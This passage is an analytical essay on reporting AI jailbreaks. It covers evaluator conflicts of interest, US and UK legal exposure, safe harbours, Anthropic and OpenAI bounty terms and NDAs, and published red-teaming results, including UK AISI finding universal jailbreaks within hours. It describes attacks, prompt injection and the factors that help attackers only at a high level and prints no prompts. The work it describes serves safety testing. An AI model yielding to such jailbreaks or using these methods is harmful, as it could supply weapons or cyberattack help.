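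Transluce's staff judge whether a flaw is a security vulnerability and whether a developer's effort justifies extending the deadline, so it matters whether they depend on the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are full of gaps. The standard's question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its competitors covers only the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left, recently consulted or are considering a job offer. Scientific journals usually look back several years; PNAS uses 48 months. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o who had earlier consulted for OpenAI. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' incentive to be accommodating about one model in the hope of being invited to test the next.

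Bak-Coleman criticizes evaluations in general and doesn't show that Transluce or anyone else has delayed or softened a disclosure for these reasons. But an evaluator who wanted to please a developer could quietly agree to an extension or classify a flaw as one that needs a long private period. This would be easier to spot if the evaluator published when it notified the developer and when the fix arrived.

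The risk grows as evaluators move inside the companies. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on all frontier developers to let independent evaluators work within them. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and have strong protection against company interference. Transluce's policy has an exception for this kind of work. When Transluce tests under privileged access, it may have signed an NDA that overrides the 60 days, and it promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows. An outsider with an ordinary account has worse access but may have more freedom to publish.

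### Usage policies and the law

Searching for a jailbreak usually breaches the developer's usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, because it involves asking the model for things those policies forbid. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and that either prohibition, read broadly, would cover normal research methods. The most likely penalty is losing the account, which is a nuisance for a hobbyist but a serious problem for a researcher whose other work depends on the same model.

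The more frightening possibility is a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which covers accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner allows. A person testing a chatbot has a valid account but uses it in a way the company prohibits, and US courts haven't fully settled when breaking a company's rules amounts to exceeding authorisation. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers from disclose.io, follows a case that may clarify this. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon using login details that customers provide, which Amazon forbids. In July 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court.

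The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whose analysis the bulletin summarises, thinks existing precedents don't clearly decide the case. Earlier rulings involved accounts that held private material, such as messages, whereas an Amazon shopping profile mostly helps the company track its customers. Kerr would treat an agent acting for an account holder as if it were the account holder, and therefore as authorised. The answer matters to jailbreak testers because many now use automated tools to send their requests. Even if Kerr is right, his test wouldn't settle what account holders may do themselves, including whether they may type forbidden requests by hand.

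Copyright law is less likely to be a problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the US Copyright Office considers petitions for exemptions, including one for security research. Petitions for the current round were due on 24 August 2026. A model's safeguards probably aren't a lock of this kind, since getting past a refusal produces new text rather than opening a protected file. Testers who use a jailbreak to extract a system prompt or passages of a book would come closer to breaking the law.

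British researchers have been asking for a legal defence to the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's equivalent of the US hacking law, but *Policy Pulse* reported in July that the reform was stalled. Researchers' advocates say the version under discussion would cover only a small part of professional security testing. It would leave out bug-bounty hunting and writing demonstration attacks.

### What a safe harbour covers

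A company can remove some of this risk by announcing in advance that it authorises good-faith testing. Anthropic does so in its HackerOne terms, promising not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. Reports must come without conditions, and finders may not demand payment or threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. Announcing a 60-day deadline, as Transluce does, presumably doesn't count as a threat, but Anthropic would decide that.

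The promise is poorly suited to jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes them from the programme, so a tester can't be sure that the safe harbour applies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same doubt about such exclusions at other developers. The rules are also written for people probing servers. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. One request may be enough to show that a database is open to strangers, but showing that a jailbreak is universal by FAR.AI's definition takes harmful answers to at least 54 of 72 questions. Under a strict reading of the rule, the last 50 of those answers could count as excessive.

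Anthropic's promise also covers only lawsuits. It doesn't cover account bans, which are more likely, and it can't bind prosecutors or other companies. Anthropic requires testers in the bounty programme to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to their requests. A similar label for jailbreak testing would help account reviewers tell researchers from criminals, although criminals would have a reason to sign up too.

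HackerOne records whether a programme has the platform's standard safe harbour and whether it has a separate one for AI. The entry for Anthropic's closed disclosure programme shows the standard safe harbour. Both fields are empty in the entry for the current terms, possibly just because nobody filled them in.

Longpre and Appel propose shifting the burden of proof to the developer, which would commit to take no legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken its published testing rules. Under Anthropic's wording, the researcher depends on the company's opinion of their good faith. The difference is small when the relationship is friendly, but it matters when a researcher has embarrassed the company and needs the protection. Neither version helps someone who has no published rules to follow, which is the usual situation for jailbreaks at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

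### Liability as a reason not to answer

Developers have legal worries of their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report, because doing so would prove that it knew about the danger. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If someone later used the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would try to find out when the developer learned of it.

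Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that developers care about liability. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI retreated after a public backlash. OpenAI's support makes it plausible that fear of lawsuits influences how companies behave, but it isn't direct evidence of how any company treats incoming reports. SpaceXAI is the company whose silence needs explaining, and its safety team may simply have been small or badly organised.

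Ignoring a report is also a poor way to avoid creating a record, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and an automated reply shows that it arrived. A jury might well think worse of a company that received evidence that its model gave chemical weapons instructions and did nothing than of one that replied, disagreed about the severity and wrote down why. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same kind of lawsuits and still invite some reports, so fear of liability doesn't force a developer to be silent. It better explains why companies don't disclose what they did with a report, since a developer that fixes a flaw without telling the finder avoids conceding that the report was right.

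Regulation could weaken the incentive to leave reports unanswered. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law, described in *Policy Pulse*, that covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028 they will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and pay for an independent safety audit every year. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm may not count as an incident. But an auditor could ask to see outsiders' reports and what the company did about each one, and the company would then find it harder to explain unanswered reports than disputed ones.

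## How jailbreak bounty programmes are run

A developer that offers money for jailbreaks has to answer the people who submit them, even those who don't win, so a bounty is a more dependable way to report a jailbreak than an unmonitored email address. In return, the developer sets nearly all the terms: who may enter, which model they may attack, what counts as a win and what they may say afterwards.

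Jailbreak bounty programmes are recent. Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that developers' bounties had not previously focused on jailbreaks and that many excluded them. OpenAI followed in July 2025.

Both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons. They assume that an attacker would need sustained help, which Anthropic puts at dozens of answers over weeks or months. Someone using narrow jailbreaks would have to find a new one every few questions, whereas a universal jailbreak might work for the whole project. The companies do not pay for one-off failures. Anthropic, for example, would not pay for proof that a model had once produced credit card details if nobody could reproduce the result.

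| Programme | Model in scope | What wins the top prize | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers | One jailbreak that draws detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Public demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A universal jailbreak that passes eight levels | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers | A verified universal jailbreak for CBRN topics | $25,000 |
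| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt, ten questions, clean chat | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt, five questions, clean chat, no moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6 and later models | A universal jailbreak that beats a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
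| Anthropic, 2026 | Models with Constitutional Classifiers | A new jailbreak that draws answers to preset biology questions | $35,000 |

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set the pattern for the company's later programmes. It offered $25,000 to the first entrant to get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user, to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks with a single prompt in a new chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

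The clean-chat condition seems to exclude attacks in which the user spends an hour steering the model before asking for anything forbidden. The winning entry is therefore a jailbreak that a casual user could paste into a chat window and use at once. The $10,000 prize covered a lesser danger, a patient attacker who might settle for ten separate prompts.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and the prizes but added that the prompt must not set off moderation, the automated checks that flag or block a conversation. Entrants now had to get past the whole system, not only the model's training. This is a fairer test of what OpenAI deploys, but a prompt that drew all ten answers and then triggered an alert would earn at most a discretionary award, even though a real attacker would already have the answers.

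In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. It also limited testing to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, so a jailbreak that worked only in ordinary ChatGPT was out of scope. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

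A shorter list is much easier to clear if the questions are equally hard. For example, a prompt that gets a full answer to any one question 80% of the time would clear five questions in a single run about one time in three, and ten questions about one time in nine. OpenAI may have made the five questions harder to compensate, but it doesn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether the 2026 prize was easier to win than the 2025 ones.

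In all three programmes, OpenAI offered the $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak. Security bounties also favour whoever reports first, but usually only among people who report the same flaw. Anthropic's security programme, for instance, pays the first reporter when reports are duplicates, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Under OpenAI's rule, a second entrant with a different jailbreak might receive only a discretionary award, even though OpenAI would have two flaws to fix. Entrants who suspected that someone else had already won therefore had little reason to finish their work.

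On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme. It doubled the reward to $50,000, including for the remaining weeks of the GPT-5.5 test, and said the programme would cover GPT-5.6 and later models. The announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer specifies that it must be the first. If OpenAI now pays for every different universal jailbreak, that probably helps entrants more than the doubled reward.

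### Who may enter, and who decides

Applicants to the 2025 bounties gave their name, affiliation and track record and wrote a 150-word plan. OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and also invited testers from a list it had already vetted. The 2026 application requires only the applicant's name, affiliation and experience. Everyone who is accepted signs an NDA. Past applicants to the GPT-5.5 bounty don't have to apply again.

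Screening entrants makes sense because they receive a list of dangerous questions and, if they succeed, the answers. Anthropic says it keeps its own programmes invite-only so that its staff can respond to submissions promptly. But screening works better for people who set out to look for a jailbreak than for those who already have one. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak by chance has to apply, wait for a decision and sign a contract before showing it to OpenAI's bounty team.

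Anthropic has run one paid contest without this screening. In February 2025 it put a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online behind its new classifiers and invited people to break through eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the contest offered $10,000 for passing every level and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne lists one of the winning entries as "borderline-universal", so even with a fixed set of levels, someone had to judge whether a technique was general enough.

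In the private programmes, the developer judges whether a jailbreak qualifies. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it would call a jailbreak universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific questions, and it gave entrants the list of ten. It is harder to define how detailed an answer must be to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that both companies grade entries against criteria entrants can't see, and they want an independent expert to hear appeals. The developer saves money and avoids embarrassment whenever it decides that an answer fell short. But publishing the full criteria for a good answer about a biological weapon would come close to publishing the answer.

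*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, proposes a test environment for people without a track record. It would contain nothing sensitive, and they could show their methods in it, perhaps with a language model marking them. Their results would stand in for a CV. The developer would have to spend something to build it, but would find people like the Melbourne lawyer who topped the rankings in the first contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

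### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic has mostly paid people to attack safeguards before it releases them. It gave invited testers early access to its next generation of defenses in the program announced in August 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*), and to an updated version of its classifiers the following May (Anthropic, 2025). A jailbreak found this way can't yet hurt anyone through the new system, and Anthropic can retrain the classifiers before launch, but the technique may still work on public models with weaker defenses. OpenAI's bounties test products that people are already using, so a winning jailbreak there works on a product in use.

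Anthropic's bounties have narrowed in scope while their maximum payouts have risen. The 2024 programme offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The 2025 programme offered up to $25,000 for CBRN alone. It closed on 18 May after about a week, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for new techniques that get its models to answer a preset list of harmful biology questions. Entrants must have relevant experience and sign an NDA.

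When Anthropic opened the Opus 4 programme, it also began accepting universal jailbreaks for biological threats from outsiders, including ones they had seen on social media or other public forums. Outsiders submit them through a form on Anthropic's help page titled *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. On the form, Anthropic set one specific question about biological weapons and promised to reply within seven days if the jailbreak worked, but it didn't say that it would pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. Anthropic's form is a partial exception for biology, though it is easy to miss.

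### Bounties that leave jailbreaks out

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks because, according to its rules, disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". It does cover attacks that hijack a user's agent, but requires them to work at least 50% of the time. The Forum post calls this threshold far too demanding, because a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt to get help with a weapon. That would be a reasonable objection to a threshold for jailbreaks, but OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% figure only to hijacked agents, where the attacker wants to catch many victims.

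Payments from the public programme have been small. When the post appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems were mostly sound, but notes that OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. Google's programme pays up to $20,000 for the most serious AI flaws in its most important products, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

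Companies other than the developers also pay people to attack models. Gray Swan runs the Arena, an online platform where participants compete for prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the October 2026 contest offered $300,000, the company's largest prize pool so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored it. The prizes were for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or forum post. The user is the victim of these attacks, whereas a jailbreak is carried out by the user, so a jailbreak that extracted weapons instructions could not have won a prize.

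Gray Swan can open such a contest to the public because the attacks take place in simulated environments, against models with their guardrails on. It also runs private arenas for frontier developers, sometimes with the guardrails off, where it vets participants and has them sign NDAs. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are able and willing to do this work as models have become harder to break and the test setups more technical. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring new people in.

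Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bounty scheme for generative AI that catalogues jailbreaks for many companies' models. 0DIN reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, eleven techniques already in the catalogue worked on it within hours. 0DIN sells a service for protecting AI systems, so it benefits from a high count, and Anthropic might not accept all eleven as jailbreaks under its stricter definition. Still, a technique bought for one model can work on the next. A developer that pays only for jailbreaks of its latest release may be leaving older methods for others to buy.

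### What a jailbreak is worth

OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, which is more than it offers for most critical security flaws but less than a third of its maximum for the worst ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that since November a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

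OpenAI's security programme also offers regular contributors better terms than its biology programme. It pays a multiplier for well-documented reports, has a five-tier loyalty scheme, and promised to top up bounties awarded in the 30 days before the increase. The biology programme advertises a single price and gives discretionary awards for partial success. Someone skilled in both kinds of work would probably earn a steadier income from finding software flaws.

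The difference in price is partly defensible. An exceptional flaw in ChatGPT could expose millions of customers to a thief, who would need no further skill. A biology jailbreak helps only someone who already wants to build a weapon and still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work. But the worst outcome of a biology jailbreak is far worse, and the bounty has to reflect that as well as the likelihood.

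A bounty also competes with what the finder could get elsewhere. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. There is little public evidence of what buyers pay, but no sensible buyer would pay much more than it costs to find another jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates that cost at under $300 for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with the right software. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same search, so a universal jailbreak for either would command a higher price.

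Even then, jailbreaks are a poor product in some ways. The developer of a hosted model can patch the jailbreak the day after the sale or ban the buyer's account. Buyers can't check a prompt without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they don't need to pay. This may be why Trim, the Russian-speaking seller, built a hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models and sold that. Customers of a tool don't have to see the prompt, and the seller can replace the prompt when it stops working.

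Cybercriminals are the most likely buyers of jailbreaks, since they can turn them into money quickly. Buyers who want a biological weapon are much rarer, and most finders would refuse to deal with them at any price. A biology bounty therefore only has to persuade an honest person that the search is worth the trouble. A bounty for cyber jailbreaks has to compete with criminals, yet neither OpenAI's biology programme nor Anthropic's current paid one covers them, and Anthropic's separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid. The two companies sensibly spend their bounty money where the potential harm is greatest, but they rely mostly on finders' conscience to keep cyber jailbreaks from being sold to criminals.

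Paying by severity wouldn't fully solve this. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a secret technique a lower score, but secrecy is a large part of what makes a jailbreak worth buying to a criminal. To win over a finder who might sell a jailbreak, a developer would have to pay for the danger it would pose if sold.

The Anthropic test with ten forbidden questions drew more than 3,000 hours of work, so one full $15,000 prize would have averaged less than $5 an hour across all participants. Someone who charges $100 an hour and expects to work for 100 hours needs a 40% chance of winning to break even on a $25,000 prize, and a 20% chance on a $50,000 one. Few people can count on such odds against the best-defended models, so most honest entrants must be taking part for other reasons, such as curiosity, access to unreleased systems or the hope of paid work later. An NDA weakens at least the last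 of these incentives, because it limits what they can show a future employer.

### The dispute over NDAs

OpenAI's bounty notices from July 2025 to April 2026 contain the same sentence: "All prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications are covered by NDA." The permanent programme also requires an NDA, though its public notice doesn't describe the terms. Anthropic forbids entrants to reveal "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Neither quoted passage sets an end date for these restrictions.

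The case for secrecy is serious, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of it. A universal jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and often afterwards, because it may still work on another company's model or when reworded. Transcripts from these programmes also contain answers to weapons questions. These risks justify keeping prompts and outputs confidential for a long time, including those from "resolved" cases.

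It doesn't justify forbidding an entrant to say that a jailbreak existed. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from a statement that GPT-5.5 had a universal biology jailbreak in May and that OpenAI fixed it in June. Customers and governments would learn how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the developer responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs do more to protect companies' reputations than to protect the public. This is a reasonable guess about motives, given how broad the terms are.

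The word "communications" in OpenAI's notices appears to cover the messages in which OpenAI tells an entrant that a submission has failed and why. A rejected jailbreak may still be too dangerous to publish, since a prompt can clear four questions out of five and fail. But the entrant also can't publicly dispute the decision, so outsiders have no way to learn whether OpenAI judges entries fairly.

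Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models pose the hardest problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether an entrant may warn a second developer after submitting a jailbreak to the first. In its policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other organisations. That freedom would matter at least as much for jailbreaks, because they often transfer between companies' models. If Barton-Cooper had submitted the template that worked on so many developers' models to one of these bounties, even emailing SpaceXAI about it might have breached the contract.

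These terms probably keep some capable people away, although the evidence is thin and consists mainly of the Hacker News complaints about the GPT-5.5 bounty. Experienced people in software security also dislike such terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, cannot see why anyone would sign such a contract just to report a company's own faults to it, particularly without a guarantee of payment. The NDA binds only those who choose to sign it, so the restrictions fall on the people most willing to cooperate. Someone like Pliny, who publishes within hours, loses nothing by staying outside.

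Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under the NDA. They would let entrants publish a high-level account after a fix, and explicitly permit them to notify governments and any other developer whose models the jailbreak affects. These changes would preserve nearly everything the safety argument for secrecy requires, but the developer would lose control over when the public learns that its safeguards failed. Under the present terms, outsiders learn what a private bounty found only when the company decides to publish it, as Anthropic did after its 2024 programme.

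## What the bounties have found

Anthropic has published results from four rounds of attacks on its classifiers, and in three of them nobody found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI has announced four biology bounties and published almost nothing about the results. Government testers have broken some of OpenAI's best-defended models within hours, so an unsuccessful bounty may be weaker evidence that a model is secure than it seems.

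### Anthropic's first test and the public demo

In the programme that Anthropic announced in August 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic reported that nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. A lighter version raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then put a demo online for anyone to attack.

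The demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the total may leave out everyone who tried and failed that level.

For five days nobody cleared all eight levels. Then four entrants did so in the last two days:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used a single jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.
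- Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline. It worked on the last question only after Senft-Grupp supplied parts of the answer, and it needed substantial changes for some of the others.
- Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, and Andres Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions, but according to HackerOne they needed several jailbreaks to do it.

Anthropic paid out $55,000, which was the $30,000 it had promised plus $25,000 for the two entrants who had missed the advertised prizes.

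Attacking the demo was easier than attacking a live product in two ways. Entrants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, because a copy of Claude graded it against an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have patched them as soon as it noticed a successful attack. The grader made some mistakes, mostly by refusing to mark submissions, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

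### The January 2026 classifiers

Anthropic tested its redesigned classifiers in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's announcement did not describe the vulnerability or who the testers were, so outsiders can't judge how skilled the testers were.

The 2026 result is probably worth more than the 2024 one, even though it rests on fewer hours, because the safeguards that held were ones ordinary customers would hardly notice, rather than very strict ones. The new system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 87% less than the original classifiers.

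### The Fable 5 bounty

Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a bounty on Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the model's release in June 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic used tasks such as exploiting a software flaw or writing ransomware in most of its testing. Testers had to get the model to carry out these tasks, which is harder than getting it to discuss them. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

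The public part of the bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two entrants found single-task jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. These entrants were attacking Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model than Fable 5, behind the same classifier and a similar probe. Anthropic accepts that the two systems were not identical, since each model needs its own probe.

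Vetted entrants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself in a private competition, and none succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say how long they worked. At the pace of the public bounty, about 100 attempts an hour, 2,000 submissions would take 20 hours, though the private entrants may have spent much longer on each. The competition was so hard that Anthropic started paying people by the hour to keep them interested.

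Entrants also worked under limits that real attackers wouldn't face. They had no programming access to the model, so they couldn't automate their attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it. Rewinding seems to help attackers. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training and let it rewind blocked conversations. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% minor because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

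Other outside testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite Fable 5's safeguards, but spent about five days adapting its method to the launch version. Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed on every task they tried. A fourth tester, which Anthropic does not name, sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests wrapped in 30 publicly available jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. That result is the most relevant for casual users, though it seems to conflict with 0DIN's count of eleven working techniques at launch.

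### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any of its biology bounties. Outsiders don't know how many people took part or whether anyone won, and the NDA prevents entrants from telling them. OpenAI described the GPT-5.5 bounty in that model's system card, but the programme had only just opened.

In its July 2026 notice, OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 with 18 days of testing left. This suggests that nobody had won it yet, unless OpenAI dropped its first-only rule at the same time.

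OpenAI has published more about its other tests. Expert testers could still get past GPT-5.5's own refusals on biology with sustained effort, but OpenAI says its classifier caught the important cases and the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had verified. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the model for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how long each took to find, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

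### What a null result can show

A bounty that nobody wins still puts a limit on how easy the safeguards are to break. Suppose each hour of work has the same small chance, r, of producing a universal jailbreak, no matter who does the work. The chance of finding none in n hours is then about e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. If r were higher than 3/n, a test of n hours would find no universal jailbreak less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on r.

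For 1,000 hours, the bound is one success per 333 hours, which is not very reassuring. At that rate, ten people working full time (400 hours a week in total) could expect to find a universal jailbreak within their first week.

| Test | What people attacked | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
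| February 2025 demo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classifiers | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| January 2026 red-teaming | Redesigned classifiers | 1,700 | 0 | One per 570 hours |
| Fable 5 public bounty | Opus 4.8, safeguards like Fable 5's | 1,000 | 0 | One per 333 hours |
| Fable 5 private bounty | Fable 5 | Not published | 0 | Unknown |

With one success instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. Although someone beat the demo, it gives a tighter limit than the Fable 5 bounty because people spent more time on it. A test that finds no universal jailbreak can therefore be weaker than one that someone beats.

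For attackers who use software, attempts may be a better unit than hours. If 100,000 attempts produce no universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the success rate is about one in 33,000. A program that sent a request every two or three seconds would make about 33,000 attempts in a day, unless the developer banned the account first.

The bound also assumes that every hour of work has the same chance of success, but in the demo it didn't. If people spread their work evenly over the week, the first five days contained about 2,600 hours in which nobody cleared all eight levels. That gives a 95% bound of at most one clearance per 880 hours, or about 1.2 in the remaining two days. Four entrants cleared the demo in those two days, which would happen only about 3% of the time even if the true rate were at the bound. The most likely reason is that each level people passed taught them something about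 a target that never changed. Anthropic also announced the prizes two days into the demo, which may have drawn in stronger entrants or persuaded people to work harder.

Many short efforts also can't replace a long one. Participants in the 2024 test spent about 16 hours on average. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of continuous work, a hundred people who each stop after 16 may never find it.

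### How fast the UK's testers get in

The biggest problem with the assumption concerns the attackers' skill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs people to break safeguards, and OpenAI reports that they needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model was using tools.

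If 10 of a bounty's 1,000 hours came from people who could find a universal jailbreak once every six hours on average, and the other 990 from people who never would, the bounty would still end without a winner about one time in five. To rule out a rate of one success per six hours among experts, a developer needs about 18 hours of unsuccessful expert work, and the hours of less skilled entrants don't count towards that. None of the published results separates the two groups.

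GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's fixed set of techniques, but UK AISI, which could adapt its attacks, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making the model any less capable.

However, OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of the policy, the written reasoning of the model that checks answers, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers get none of this, so they would probably need longer. A skilled criminal group would probably need somewhere between the time UK AISI took and the hundreds of hours that the bounties suggest, but the evidence doesn't narrow the range much further.

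UK AISI's testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI warned that these times don't measure how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak compared with other models, because the testing window was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task. The times therefore don't show that Fable 5 is about as easy to break as GPT-5.5.

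UK AISI's earlier work suggests that safeguards had been improving. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. The gains varied by subject, with jailbreaks taking about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI had still broken every system it tested.

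### Why Anthropic could say there was no universal jailbreak

In June 2026, days after the Fable 5 system card described UK AISI's early success, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model. Both accounts can be true because Anthropic defines "universal" strictly.

In the system card, Anthropic divides jailbreaks into task-specific ones and universal ones, which "unblock most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". The tasks on its list are mostly jobs for the model to carry out, some of them long. UK AISI's jailbreak got answers to single questions and sometimes a few steps of a longer attack, so it wasn't universal by that definition. It wasn't task-specific either, since it worked in more than one area of hacking.

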